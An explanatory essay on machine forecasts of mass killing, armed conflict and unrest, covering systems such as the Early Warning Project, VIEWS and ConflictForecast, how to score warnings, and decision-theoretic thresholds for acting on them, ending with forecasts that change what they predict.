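# When to Act on Machine Forecasts of Mass Violence and Unrest

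## What the systems predict and what acting on a forecast means

Conflict forecasting uses statistical models and, more recently, AI systems to estimate how likely violence is in a given place and period. It covers collective violence, meaning violence by or against groups, from riots and communal clashes to armed conflict and mass killing. Governments, UN bodies, aid agencies and police forces receive these forecasts. Several of the main systems publish theirs online, so forecasts are usually easy to get. The hard part is deciding how high a risk has to be before anyone acts on it.

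In December 2025 the Early Warning Project, a joint programme of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, put the chance of a new mass killing in India before the end of 2026 at 7.5%. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that only Myanmar, Chad and Sudan ranked higher among the 168 countries.

The forecast puts the odds at about twelve to one against a mass killing in India, so a government that assumed one was coming would probably be wrong. But the risk is still high compared with the average country's, which was 1.6% over two years in the previous edition, and a mass killing here means the deliberate killing of at least a thousand civilians. India's probability has hardly changed since the 2022–23 edition, which gave it a 1-in-14 chance, or about 7%, according to Feminism in India's *Early Warning Project Report Warns Of Hindutva Politics' Mass Killing Risks*.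 Its rank rose from eighth in that edition to fourth in 2025, so an official who looked only at the ranks could think the risk had grown more than it had. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* misreported the probability as "75 per cent".

The forecast covers 2025 and 2026 but uses 2024 data and came out when nearly half the period had passed. If no mass killing had begun by then, and if the risk was spread evenly over the two years, the remaining risk for 2026 was closer to 4%.

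### From yearly rankings to next-day forecasts

The Early Warning Project publishes its ranking once a year, and its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) describes the method. Researchers start with a record of mass killings since 1960 and more than 30 variables, including population size, infant mortality, recent coup attempts and restrictions on political parties. They fit a logistic regression, a standard technique for turning such variables into a probability, with a penalty that shrinks the weight of variables that add little to the prediction. Then they apply the model to the latest year's data. In effect, they identify the countries that most resemble past cases in the year or two before the killing began.

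Their definition requires armed groups to deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians in their own country within a year, and to target them as members of a group. It excludes attacks across a border and communal riots with several hundred dead. The forecast covers only the start of a new episode, so for Sudan or Myanmar, where mass killings are already under way, the figure is the chance of an additional one by a different perpetrator or against a different group.

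The ranking is meant for officials and organisations that have money and attention to distribute. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* notes that a US law, the Global Fragility Act of 2019, names the ranking among the lists that may guide the president's choice of priority countries. The project treats the top 30 countries as high-risk and recommends that policy makers consider whether they give each of them enough attention. Because the cut-off is a rank, exactly 30 countries count as high-risk every year, whatever the level of risk worldwide.

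The Kofi Annan Foundation produces a similar country list for elections. Its *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026* (2025) put the likelihood of violence at about 97% for Venezuela and 98% for Burundi. The foundation is inconsistent about whether the index predicts violence. Its *Introducing a new tool to Predict Election-Related Violence* describes the next edition as highlighting elevated risks "rather than predicting violence".

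Other systems issue new forecasts every month, including the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. According to PRIO's *VIEWS* page, it forecasts deaths in state-based conflict (fighting in which at least one side is a government) one to 36 months ahead, for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of 55 by 55 km. It also gives the probability that deaths will pass set levels. In late 2025, PRIO (2025) projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan for 2026. The Sudan figure was more than double the projection of a month earlier.

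Those are central estimates, which can hide the risk of a sudden catastrophe. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that 87% of country-months have no conflict deaths. A country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths next month and a 99% chance of none has an average of 1.2, about the same as a country where one or two people die every month, but only the first is at risk of a sudden catastrophe. The VIEWS team therefore asked contributors to its challenge to forecast a range of outcomes and the probability of each.

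The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS, but its developers rarely learn how. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the team's funders, attributes this to political sensitivities. The exception is the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, which is working with the team on a way to build the forecasts directly into funding decisions.

ConflictForecast, a second monthly system, sorts more than six million newspaper articles into 15 topics and combines the topic shares with each place's history of violence (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon 2024, *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*). It forecasts three and twelve months ahead for more than 170 countries, and twelve months ahead for about 65,000 grid squares. At the country level it has three targets: any violence (at least one battle-related death), armed conflict (0.5 deaths per million inhabitants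 in a month), and deaths per head. Under the armed conflict definition, a country of 10 million meets the threshold at five deaths a month and a country of 100 million at fifty. The main aim is to solve what Mueller, Rauh and Seimon call the hard problem, predicting outbreaks in countries without a recent history of violence. Where violence has recurred for years, that history is already a powerful predictor.

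The conflict-data organisation ACLED runs a third system, the Conflict Alert System (CAST), which forecasts events instead of deaths. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes forecasts of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province of the world for the next six four-week periods. Each forecast has a high and a low scenario, is updated weekly, and appears beside the recent average for the same place. Because CAST's main output is a number of events, an official who acts when the probability of an outbreak exceeds 10% cannot apply that rule without first deciding how large a rise counts as an outbreak.

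Unrest forecasts are made days ahead. EMBERS, an early system, began operating in November 2012 with support from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, report that it drew on tweets, news, blogs and economic data from ten Latin American countries and emailed the agency about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave the city, the date, the group likely to protest, the grievance and a probability. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026), in *From Seasonality to Semantics*, use Bolivian news headlines to forecast roadblocks one to seven days ahead for people planning freight. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) presents models of the next day's protest activity.

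Police also use tools like these. ACS's *Police AI use raises bias secrecy fears* covers the Australian use of software from the company Fivecast and cites a case study in which the software found "a protest staging location". The software also scores individuals by their online associations, which goes well beyond forecasts about places.

Researchers have also begun to test language models as conflict forecasters. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) gives models 60 days of structured evidence about a conflict, including scores from conventional forecasting models, and asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130% of the two-week baseline. The main test has 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. All five countries were already violent, so the models are forecasting escalation rather than the onset of violence in a peaceful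 country.

### What a response can be

Tim Sweijs and Joris Teer of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies define early warning as a timely message about an imminent crisis that enables someone to prevent the crisis, soften its impact or prepare for its consequences (*Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems*, 2022). In their account, a credible person then takes the warning to the decision-makers, who debate it before any action. Hegre and colleagues consider softening the impact the more realistic use of a conflict forecast.

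Responses to a forecast range from a few days of extra analysis to war. A foreign ministry can commission a closer study, ask its embassy to report more often, send mediators, or pay local groups that calm disputes. Aid agencies can move food and medicine into a district before the roads close. Anyone with an audience can issue a public warning, although that may frighten the people it is supposed to protect. More forcefully, a government can deploy police, ban gatherings or detain suspected organisers, and other states can impose sanctions or intervene militarily.

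Who is harmed by a mistake, and how, changes along this range. If a study of India was unnecessary, the ministry has wasted some money. If police detain organisers when no riot would have happened, innocent people have lost their liberty. The same probability can therefore be high enough for one response and far too low for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether 7.5% is "high" without naming the response. The action threshold is the probability above which a given response is taken. Each response needs its own threshold, based on how bad a missed outbreak and a false alarm would be.

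For a figure like India's, the researchers recommend only mild responses, namely more attention and country studies to find out what drives the risk. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum has published a brief on India with policy options for the Indian government and for others such as the US. The restraint is justified because the model identifies countries that resemble past cases and does not identify causes. For instance, countries that have not accepted a particular UN human rights protocol carry a higher estimated risk, but the project warns that pressing them to ratify it might not prevent any killings. Separate analysis is needed to work out which response might help and who should carry it out. Sending in more police is a poor remedy where the police are the danger, and the forecast covers killings by state forces as well as by rebels and militias.

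"Imminent" in the Dutch definition does not refer to a fixed period. For a police commander it means tonight or tomorrow, because officers can reach a square in hours but cannot guard it for a year. A diplomat may need months to bring two hostile parties into talks, so violence expected next summer is already pressing in the winter. Violence can reasonably be treated as imminent once the time left is about equal to the time the response takes, because waiting for a surer forecast would then mean giving up that response.

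Waiting can help because later forecasts can be more specific. A commander can't use a yearly probability for the whole of India to choose which town to protect, but a mediator who waits for a next-day protest forecast has no time to travel.

### How to measure a warning

An action threshold turns a probability into either a warning or no warning, and there are four possible outcomes. A warning followed by an outbreak is a hit. A warning is a false positive (a false alarm) if no violence would have occurred even without a response. When there is no warning, an outbreak is a false negative (a missed outbreak), and continued peace is a correct silence.

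In an invented example, a system monitors 100 districts for ten months, which makes 1,000 district-months. Outbreaks occur in ten of those district-months. The system issues 50 warnings, and nobody acts on any of them.

| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| No warning | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of warnings followed by violence, is 6 of 50, or 12%. Recall, the share of outbreaks preceded by a warning, is 6 of 10, or 60%. An official who receives one of these warnings should expect no violence to follow about seven times in eight. The warning is still informative because the base rate, the frequency of outbreaks across all cases, is only 1%. A warned district is therefore twelve times as likely as the average district to see violence.

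Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of correct calls, is misleading here. The system is right in 952 cases out of 1,000, but one that never warned of anything would score higher, with 990.

Lowering the threshold usually raises recall but reduces precision. If the operators issue 100 warnings instead of 50 and catch eight outbreaks, recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 8%. A language model that answered yes to all 310 cases in the escalation test above would have 100% recall but only 21% precision, because deaths passed the mark in 21% of the cases.

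The assumption that nobody acted on the warnings also matters. If mediators had gone to the 50 warned districts, some of the 44 quiet ones might have stayed quiet because of the mediation. The table would look the same, so nobody could tell from it which warnings had been false.

Published probabilities differ so much largely because forecasters choose events with different base rates. In the year to July 2025, 77 countries, or 40%, had at least one conflict death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). The Early Warning Project counts a new mass killing in about 1.4% of countries in a given year. Roadblocks disrupted Bolivia's main routes on roughly four days in ten. A 90% forecast of election violence and a 7.5% forecast of mass killing may be equally good, because mass killings are much rarer.

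Rarity also drags precision down, even if the forecasters' skill stays the same. Call the false-alarm rate the share of peaceful cases that draw a warning, which is 44 of 990 in the table, or 4.4%. Then:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

With recall at 60% and the false-alarm rate at 4.4%, a base rate of 1% gives the 12% precision shown in the table. At the escalation test's base rate of 21%, precision would be 78%. If outbreaks occurred in one district-month out of 1,000, it would be just over 1%.

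Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it predicts. The EMBERS team reported an average of about nine days, but measured it to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so a warning issued after the protest but before the newspaper story could still count as a success. That is a reasonable way to test whether a system beats the news, but a police commander would want lead time measured to the protest itself.

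A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Calibration lets readers take 7.5% at face value, but it is not enough on its own. A forecaster who gave every country the same 1.4% each year would be well calibrated but would not help anyone choose between countries. To check a figure like India's, researchers have to collect many forecasts of about that size, say a hundred, and see whether seven or eight of them ended in a mass killing. One country's outcome is not enough. If 2026 ends without a mass killing in India, that will barely count against the forecast, which made a peaceful outcome far more likely.

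## Decision theory: where the threshold should lie

An official who trusts a forecast still needs to know the cost of the response, the damage an outbreak would do, and the effectiveness of the response, meaning the probability that it prevents an outbreak that would otherwise have happened. Decision theory combines these figures by comparing expected values, which are averages of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

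### The basic rule

Let p be the forecast probability of an outbreak, L the damage it would cause, e the effectiveness of the response and I its cost. On average the response avoids damage of p × e × L, so it is worth taking when

p × e × L > I

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the action threshold:

threshold = I ÷ (e × L)

The government pays for the response whether or not an outbreak was coming, but it benefits only if one was coming and the response stops it. If e × L is smaller than I, the threshold is above 100%, and the response isn't worth its cost even when an outbreak is certain.

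The economists Mueller and Rauh (2021) apply this reasoning to an early version of the ConflictForecast model in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. They assume that an outbreak does damage with a present value of $100bn and that a month of intervention costs $1bn. If interventions prevent one outbreak in four, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4%. If they prevent one in twenty, the threshold is 20%.

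Mueller and Rauh found their thresholds by simulating the total cost of every possible cutoff, using the model's month-ahead forecasts for about 190 countries from 2005 to 2020. A false alarm cost $1bn and a missed outbreak $100bn. An outbreak that drew an intervention cost $76bn on average, the $1bn response plus three-quarters of the damage. Total cost was lowest at a cutoff of 4.7% when interventions were effective and close to 20% when they were not. The small gap between 4.7% and 4% is expected, because the two would match exactly only if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the sample were very large.

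With the 4.7% cutoff, governments would have intervened about 25 times a month, and 16% of those interventions would have come just before a real onset. That share is much higher than the 4% threshold because it is an average over every country above the cutoff, including some that had only just stopped fighting, where the risk of relapse is close to 40%. The threshold concerns the marginal case, a country only just above the cutoff. An official who used the 16% average as the threshold would ignore every country between 4% and 16%, although intervening in a country at 10% avoids $2.5bn of expected damage for $1bn.

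The average does show what the policy as a whole achieves. Each month the governments spend $25bn, reach four countries where an outbreak is coming, and prevent one of the four outbreaks, which saves $75bn after costs. Over the test period the savings come to about $14 trillion, close to the $13 trillion that Mueller and Rauh report. With ineffective interventions, they report a saving of only $1 trillion.

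The same intervention loses money if a government doesn't use a forecast to decide where to intervene. Outbreaks follow about 3% of peaceful months, so a government that intervened everywhere would avoid $750m of expected damage for each $1bn it spent. In countries with no conflict deaths for ten years, the base rate is about 0.2%, and each $1bn would avoid only $50m of expected damage.

The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. Mueller and Rauh's 4% is the risk for one month, which they compare with one month's spending. India's 7.5% covered two years, or roughly 0.3% a month. On their figures, spending $1bn a month in India would avoid only about $80m of expected damage a month. A one-off $1bn programme that stayed 25% effective for the whole two years would avoid about $1.9bn, so it would be worth funding.

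The weakest assumption is that an outbreak does $100bn of damage. Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever a country has at least one death from armed conflict after a month with none. Their data contain 2,112 such outbreaks since 1989, and at $100bn each the damage would come to $211 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. They cite a World Bank estimate that Syria lost $226bn of output between 2011 and 2016, and note that the full cost of that war was much higher. But Syria's war was one of the worst of the period, and most of the outbreaks they count are far smaller. If the average outbreak did $10bn of damage, the 4% threshold would rise to 40%.

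### When a false alarm does harm

So far a false alarm has cost only the price of the response. Many responses also hurt people when no violence was coming. A public warning, for instance, may lead families to flee and lose their harvest. Let h be the harm a response does in such a case. The response is worth taking when the damage it avoids exceeds its cost plus the expected harm:

p × e × L > I + (1 − p) × h

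Solving for p gives

threshold = (I + h) ÷ (e × L + h)

With Mueller and Rauh's figures and a harm of $10bn from responding when no outbreak is coming, the threshold rises from 4% to 11 ÷ 35, or 31%. The response gains $24bn on average if an outbreak is coming ($25bn of avoided damage minus its $1bn cost) and loses $11bn if none is. The odds of an outbreak therefore have to be better than 11 to 24.

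Even a modest harm per false alarm matters a great deal at a low threshold, because false alarms are so common there. Among countries with a 4% risk, 24 of every 25 interventions are false alarms. If each false alarm does $10bn of harm, the 24 together do $240bn, while the remaining intervention is expected to save $25bn. A harm of only $1bn per false alarm would nearly double the threshold, to 7.7%.

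Some responses, such as a curfew that shuts shops, do the same harm whether or not an outbreak was coming. That harm is added to the cost of the response, so the threshold becomes (I + h) ÷ (e × L). With the same figures, the threshold rises from 31% to 44% because the response now also does harm when it was needed.

These formulas treat harm as separate from effectiveness, but a response can itself provoke violence, for instance if soldiers sent to calm a town threaten its people. If a response causes more outbreaks than it prevents, its effectiveness is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify it. How often this happens, and how large h is in practice, are empirical questions.

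### A threshold for each response

A government usually chooses among several responses, and the mildest worthwhile one is often not the best. In an invented example, an outbreak would do damage of 100. Monitoring the country more closely costs 0.05 and prevents 2% of outbreaks, sending mediators costs 1 and prevents 25%, and deploying peacekeepers costs 10 and prevents 40%. The government takes only one of these steps at a time. The table gives the expected net benefit of each (damage avoided minus cost).

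| Probability of an outbreak | Monitoring | Mediation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01 | −0.25 | −8.8 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.5 | −6 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 9 | 6 |
| 75% | 1.45 | 17.75 | 20 |

Below 2.5%, the government should do nothing, because even monitoring costs more than it saves. Monitoring is the best choice from 2.5% to 4.1%, and mediation is best from 4.1% to 60%. The government should deploy only above 60%.

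Deploying troops is better than doing nothing once the probability of an outbreak exceeds 25%, so an official who compared only those two options would send troops at 40%. But mediation is the better choice at that probability and costs a tenth as much. Troops are 15 points more effective than mediators and cost 9 more, so they become the better choice only above 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. Each stronger response therefore has to justify its extra cost by its extra effectiveness. If deployment also did harm of 10 whenever no outbreak was coming, the threshold for sending troops would rise to 76%.

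VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* notes that a forecaster must decide what level of risk warrants a warning. A forecaster who publishes the probability lets each responder choose its own threshold, so an embassy can act at 3% and a defence ministry at 60%.

### Acting now or waiting

The rule compares acting with never acting, but an official can often wait a month and decide with a better forecast. Waiting avoids spending money on a false alarm, though a later response may work less well.

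Suppose, in another invented case, that the risk is 10%, the damage is 100, and mediation costs 1 and is 25% effective. Acting now has an expected net benefit of 1.5. By next month, the forecast will either rise to 40%, with a probability of one in five, or fall to 2.5%. An official who waits will send mediators only if it rises. If mediation is still 25% effective then, waiting has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × (10 − 1), or 1.8, so the official should wait even though 10% is well above the threshold. If effectiveness has dropped to 20%, waiting is worth only 1.4, and the official should act now. The break-even point is about 21%, so even a small loss of effectiveness can outweigh the benefit of a much sharper forecast.

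Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a formal model of this choice and applied it to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Every half-day, an analyst receives a signal and revises the probabilities of where the Japanese aircraft carriers are and where they are heading. She then projects when they could strike and compares the expected losses if she issues an alert now with those if she issues it at each later time. If a later alert looks better, she waits for the next signal and repeats the calculation. An alert for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, had to come at least two days before a strike. Blum and Paté-Cornell also discounted later losses by 1.5% a day, which gives the analyst a reason to wait, because American commanders thought that every day without war helped them prepare.

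The only evidence in the model was the Japanese carriers' radio silence. American stations had last picked up signals they attributed to the carriers on 26 November, and naval intelligence concluded that the ships were still in home waters. In the model, each further half-day of silence made it slightly more likely that the carriers were on their way to Oahu. The probability stayed low because Blum and Paté-Cornell started from what American officials believed at the time, which they estimated as about an 86% chance that the target was Manila Bay and under 10% that it was Oahu. On 5 December the chance of an attack on Oahu within four days was still only about half a percent. Yet the model had produced an Oahu alert on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the chance of a strike within two days was too small to show on their graph.

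The reason is that the model assumes a surprise strike on Oahu would cause 100,000 times as much loss as an alert, and that a timely alert would prevent all of the damage. The basic rule therefore gives a threshold of one in 100,000. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how commanders weighed these losses and chose the figures by their own sense of history. They acknowledge that the model's alert depends strongly on these figures. If the loss from an alert had been a hundred times greater, the threshold would have been one in a thousand.

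The example therefore does not show that the model would have saved the fleet. A navy that acted on every one-in-100,000 risk would be on alert for most of the year, and its alerts would soon become a greater burden than the model assumes. The model also treats war as certain to come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false. That was reasonable for the Pacific in 1941, but it does not fit a country where most warnings are followed by peace. Analysts can also apply the method only to attacks they have already imagined. The exercise does show that the most likely target need not be the one to warn about first.

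In practice, governments tend to wait too long. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning without response* describes how decision-makers often fail to acknowledge a threat until violence visibly disrupts aid and business, by which time the chance to prevent it has passed. In the example above, they wait for the 40% forecast and overlook that mediation no longer works by then.

### Prevention when violence keeps coming back

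Mueller and Rauh's static cost model treats each month as a separate decision and ignores what the government will do later. But almost 90% of the outbreaks in their data came within two years of the previous conflict, so one outbreak makes others likely, and preventing it may prevent those too. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this with a Markov model, in which a country moves between stages of risk with fixed probabilities. The policymaker faces a recurring risk and can act early to prevent violence or late to de-escalate it. Timing each action is an optimal stopping problem, in which the policymaker compares the value of acting now with the value of keeping the choice open at every date.

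Good de-escalation policies weaken the case for prevention. If de-escalation costs 10 and cuts the damage from an outbreak from 100 to 60, the total loss from an outbreak is 70. Under the basic rule, the threshold for a preventive response that costs 1 and is 25% effective then rises from 4% to 5.7%. By contrast, prevention makes de-escalation more attractive, presumably because peace is worth more if the government can later protect it.

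They estimate the gain from using forecasts at more than 60% of GDP. A figure that large makes sense only as a total over many future years. It also depends on the costs and effectiveness they assumed, as the version of the model published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows.

In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) sort every country into one of 12 risk stages for each month from 2000 to April 2023. Countries in stages 1 to 4 are at very low risk. Those in stages 5 and 6 have usually been peaceful for years but show a raised risk. Most countries in stages 7 to 10 have recently had a conflict, and in stages 11 and 12 violence is under way. They then count how often countries move from each stage to each of the others within three months. In a simplified version with four groups, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of still being at very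 low risk three months later. A country in high violence cannot return directly to very low risk and has to pass through the high-risk stages first.

The model does not specify what a policy consists of, only that it makes moves towards calmer stages more likely and moves towards violence less likely. A policy costs $3 per person a year, plus an amount that rises with the number of deaths expected in each stage. This is set against lost economic growth, deaths at $900,000 each, refugees at $100 each, and the cost of emergency and security aid. The computer then finds the best policy for each stage, assuming the best response to whatever happens later.

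For countries without recent violence, each dollar spent on prevention returns between $26 and $75. The return is up to $103 for high-risk countries with recent violence and $27 for countries experiencing high violence. An earlier World Bank study put the average return at $16.

The effectiveness assumed for these returns is unclear. The main text illustrates the policy with 10% effectiveness, which the economists say amounts to a 7–10% reduction in violence, but their appendix attributes the headline returns to a "neutral" scenario with 5% effectiveness. The appendix is more specific and probably correct, which would make the returns less optimistic than the main text suggests. Both figures are assumptions. The economists also ran a pessimistic scenario with 2% effectiveness.

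The cost is a bigger issue. For a country of 10 million people, $3 a head comes to $30m a year. The static model used a cost of $1bn a month, or $12bn a year, which is 400 times as much. This largely explains why intervening everywhere loses money in the static model, while the dynamic one shows large returns even for countries without recent violence. With returns that high, the action threshold falls almost to zero.

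Evidence in the same paper suggests that $3 may be too low. The economists estimate that an unexpected improvement in the government's budget balance of at least 1.5% of GDP reduces conflict deaths by about 9%. Funding that improvement with grants would cost around $10 a head in Chad and $100 in Libya. If nothing else changed, a return of $75 would shrink to about $22 at Chad's cost and about $2 at Libya's. But such grants also pay for schools and clinics, so counting the whole sum as the cost of conflict prevention is an overstatement.

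The returns also depend heavily on lost growth, which the economists estimate by comparing each country's growth across stages. They accept that this may partly confuse cause and effect, since a failing economy can cause a war as well as result from one. When they leave growth out, returns are much lower, and in the pessimistic scenario prevention pays in only four of the 12 stages. In three of those four, most countries have recently had a conflict. The case for helping countries that have just emerged from war is therefore more robust than the case for acting where peace has lasted for years.

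### More cases than teams

The rule assumes that a government can respond wherever the benefit exceeds the cost. But mediators and peacekeepers are scarce, and a ministry with ten teams cannot serve 25 countries. Sending a team to one country therefore has the additional cost of the good it would have done elsewhere. If a team could achieve a net benefit of $2bn in the best country still waiting for one, it should go to another country only if it would achieve more there. With Mueller and Rauh's figures, that requires a probability above 12% instead of 4%.

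The ministry should rank countries by the expected damage a team would prevent, not by risk alone. Suppose mediation would work one time in twenty in a country with a 30% risk of an outbreak, and three times in ten in a country with an 8% risk. If an outbreak would do $100bn of damage in either country, a team would prevent $1.5bn of expected damage in the first and $2.4bn in the second. Mueller and Rauh assume that prevention is equally effective everywhere. If it is less effective where the risk is higher, there may be a level of risk above which prevention is no longer the best use of a team.

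The Early Warning Project's list of 30 high-risk countries works like a capacity limit. A fixed number suits an office whose analysts can follow about 30 countries however calm or violent the year, but it makes less sense for funding, because a government can spend more in a violent year and save money in a calm one.

Better forecasts should change how governments use scarce teams. *Prediction Technologies and Optimal Loss Prevention*, a theoretical paper that covers problems from hospital care to snowstorms, finds that more accurate predictions favour less frequent but more intense responses, and that total spending can fall. A government that can tell which five of its 25 warnings are serious has less reason to send a small mission to all 25.

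Forecasts also contain random error, which can push a country over the threshold. *Toward robust early-warning models* (Holopainen and Sarlin, 2015) points out that a predicted probability of a banking crisis may pass its threshold through sampling error alone, and proposes tests for this. For a single decision near the threshold, the mistake costs little. If the true risk is 3% and the government acts on a forecast of 5%, it loses $0.25bn on average by Mueller and Rauh's figures. The error matters more when a ministry picks its ten highest forecasts out of 190, because some will rank that high partly through random error, and their true risks will tend to be lower than forecast.

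### Pricing lives and deciding whose losses count

The formula requires deaths and money to be on the same scale. The IMF version values each death at $900,000. This is a "value of a statistical life", an estimate of what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one whole life. It comes from a study of how people choose between risky means of transport. At that value, the deaths in a mass killing of 1,000 civilians, the minimum under the Early Warning Project's definition, amount to $0.9bn of damage. Counting only deaths, a $1bn response would therefore not be worthwhile at any probability. At $9m per death, with an effectiveness of 25%, the threshold for the same response would be 44%.

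Many people will find this repugnant. A practical worry is that poorer people can pay less to avoid risks, so estimates of this kind tend to put a lower value on their lives. A government can address that worry by using one value for everybody. Franzoni (2022), in *Prevention Policy in an Uncertain Environment*, gives a related argument for consistency. He finds that when the benefits and costs of prevention are uncertain, the best policy fixed in advance supports a value of life that stays the same however events turn out.

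The usual reply to the first point is that officials put a value on lives even when they refuse to state it. A ministry that turns down a $1bn mission with a 2% chance of saving 10,000 people has in effect valued each of the 200 expected lives saved at less than $5m. Stating the figure at least lets others challenge it. When a response would itself kill people, officials can also compare deaths directly, without using money. If a deployment would kill 20 people in accidents and clashes, and has a 40% chance of preventing a massacre of 1,000, it saves more lives than it takes, on average, once the risk of the massacre passes 5%.

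But this reply does not cover responses such as detaining innocent people, which may be wrong even when the expected benefit is large. No value of h expresses that properly. It is better to rule out such responses first and then use thresholds to choose among the rest.

The government paying for a response also has to decide whose losses to count. *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, which presents a version of the dynamic model made for the British foreign ministry, estimated that stronger prevention would save $26bn a month in expected costs, of which Britain would gain $630m, or about 2.4%. If Britain counted only that share of Mueller and Rauh's $100bn in damage, its loss would be $2.4bn. An intervention with an effectiveness of 25% would then avoid at most $0.6bn and cost $1bn, so no probability would be high enough to justify it. Britain would need to count other people's losses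 or share the cost with others who benefit. If each country paid in proportion to its gain, they would all have the same 4% threshold.

### Unknown effectiveness and rare catastrophes

Critics can fairly say the formula only looks precise, because nobody knows e. Mueller and Rauh write that good estimates of the cost and effectiveness of prevention are hard to find. Lowering e from 25% to 5% raises their threshold fivefold, and at 1% the threshold reaches 100%.

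An official who is unsure how effective a response would be can still set a threshold. If the evidence leaves 5% and 25% effectiveness equally likely, the official should use the average, 15%, because the expected benefit is proportional to effectiveness. For a $1bn response to violence that would cause $100bn of damage, the threshold is then 6.7%. That is well below 12%, the midpoint between the thresholds for 25% and 5% effectiveness (4% and 20%). The official can also calculate how effective the response would have to be to justify its cost. In a country with a 10% risk of violence, it would have to be 10% effective. Experienced mediators may not know their exact success rate, but they can often say whether it is likely to be better than one in ten.

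The damage from an outbreak is just as uncertain, because wars differ so much in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) estimates from simulations that a hypothetical new civil war would most commonly cause around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria, with a wide spread around those figures. The formula uses the average damage, which can depend mostly on a few enormous wars. Suppose that 95 outbreaks in 100 do $20bn of damage and the other five do $1,620bn. The average is $100bn, and the threshold for a $1bn response with an effectiveness of 25% is 4%. If the response can stop only the smaller outbreaks, the threshold is 21%. A government therefore has to judge whether its response would work against the largest wars, which it has the least experience of.

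A government can use the VIEWS probabilities for different death tolls to estimate the benefit of intervention separately for small and large outbreaks, and then add the results. Some would also give catastrophes extra weight, because they think a society can recover more easily from many small losses than from a single huge one. That lowers the threshold for acting, but the government has to treat the dangers of its own response in the same way. If a deployment has a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off a $1,620bn war, the expected cost of that risk is $1.6bn, more than the whole intervention costs in Mueller and Rauh's model.

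## Theory of forecasts that change what they predict

The decision rule treats the risk as fixed until someone responds. Mueller and Rauh state this assumption and concede that it may fail, because a published forecast can change what people inside and outside the country believe, and so change the risk. A forecast is self-defeating if it makes the predicted event less likely, usually because someone acts on it, and self-fulfilling if it makes the event more likely.

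### Can a public forecast come true?

Economists have long debated forecasts that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. In 1928 he argued that an authoritative economic forecast would lead people to change their plans, which would change the economy and make the forecast wrong. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't affect the weather.

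Two papers answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. They showed that a forecaster who allows for the forecast's own effect can still be right. Let R(p) be the risk that results when forecasters publish the probability p. The forecast is correct if

p = R(p)

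A forecast is a fixed point if the real risk after publishing it equals the forecast risk. Suppose a region has a 30% risk of an outbreak of violence if nobody expects one, and each percentage point of forecast risk brings in enough help to cut the real risk by half a point. The real risk after a forecast of p is then R(p) = 30% − p/2. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the real risk falls to 15% and the forecast looks alarmist. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the real risk is also 20%, so 20% is the fixed point.

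A fixed point always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the risk jump. On a graph of the resulting risk against the forecast, R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

More than one forecast may be accurate once people react to it. Suppose a town has two militias. If the published risk is 5%, neither militia arms and the risk stays at 5%. If the published risk is 40%, both arm and the risk rises to 40%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to publish the peaceful one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or describing the world better, from steering, or moving the world to a state where the predictions do well.

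Modern research on this problem, called performative prediction, began with a 2020 paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues. They studied models that engineers regularly retrain on new data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces would not change it. In the invented region, a model that first forecasts a 30% risk moves to 15% after one retraining, then to 22.5% and 18.75%, and settles at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. Here, a one-point change in the forecast moves the risk by half a point. If it moved the risk by more than one point, the swings would grow.

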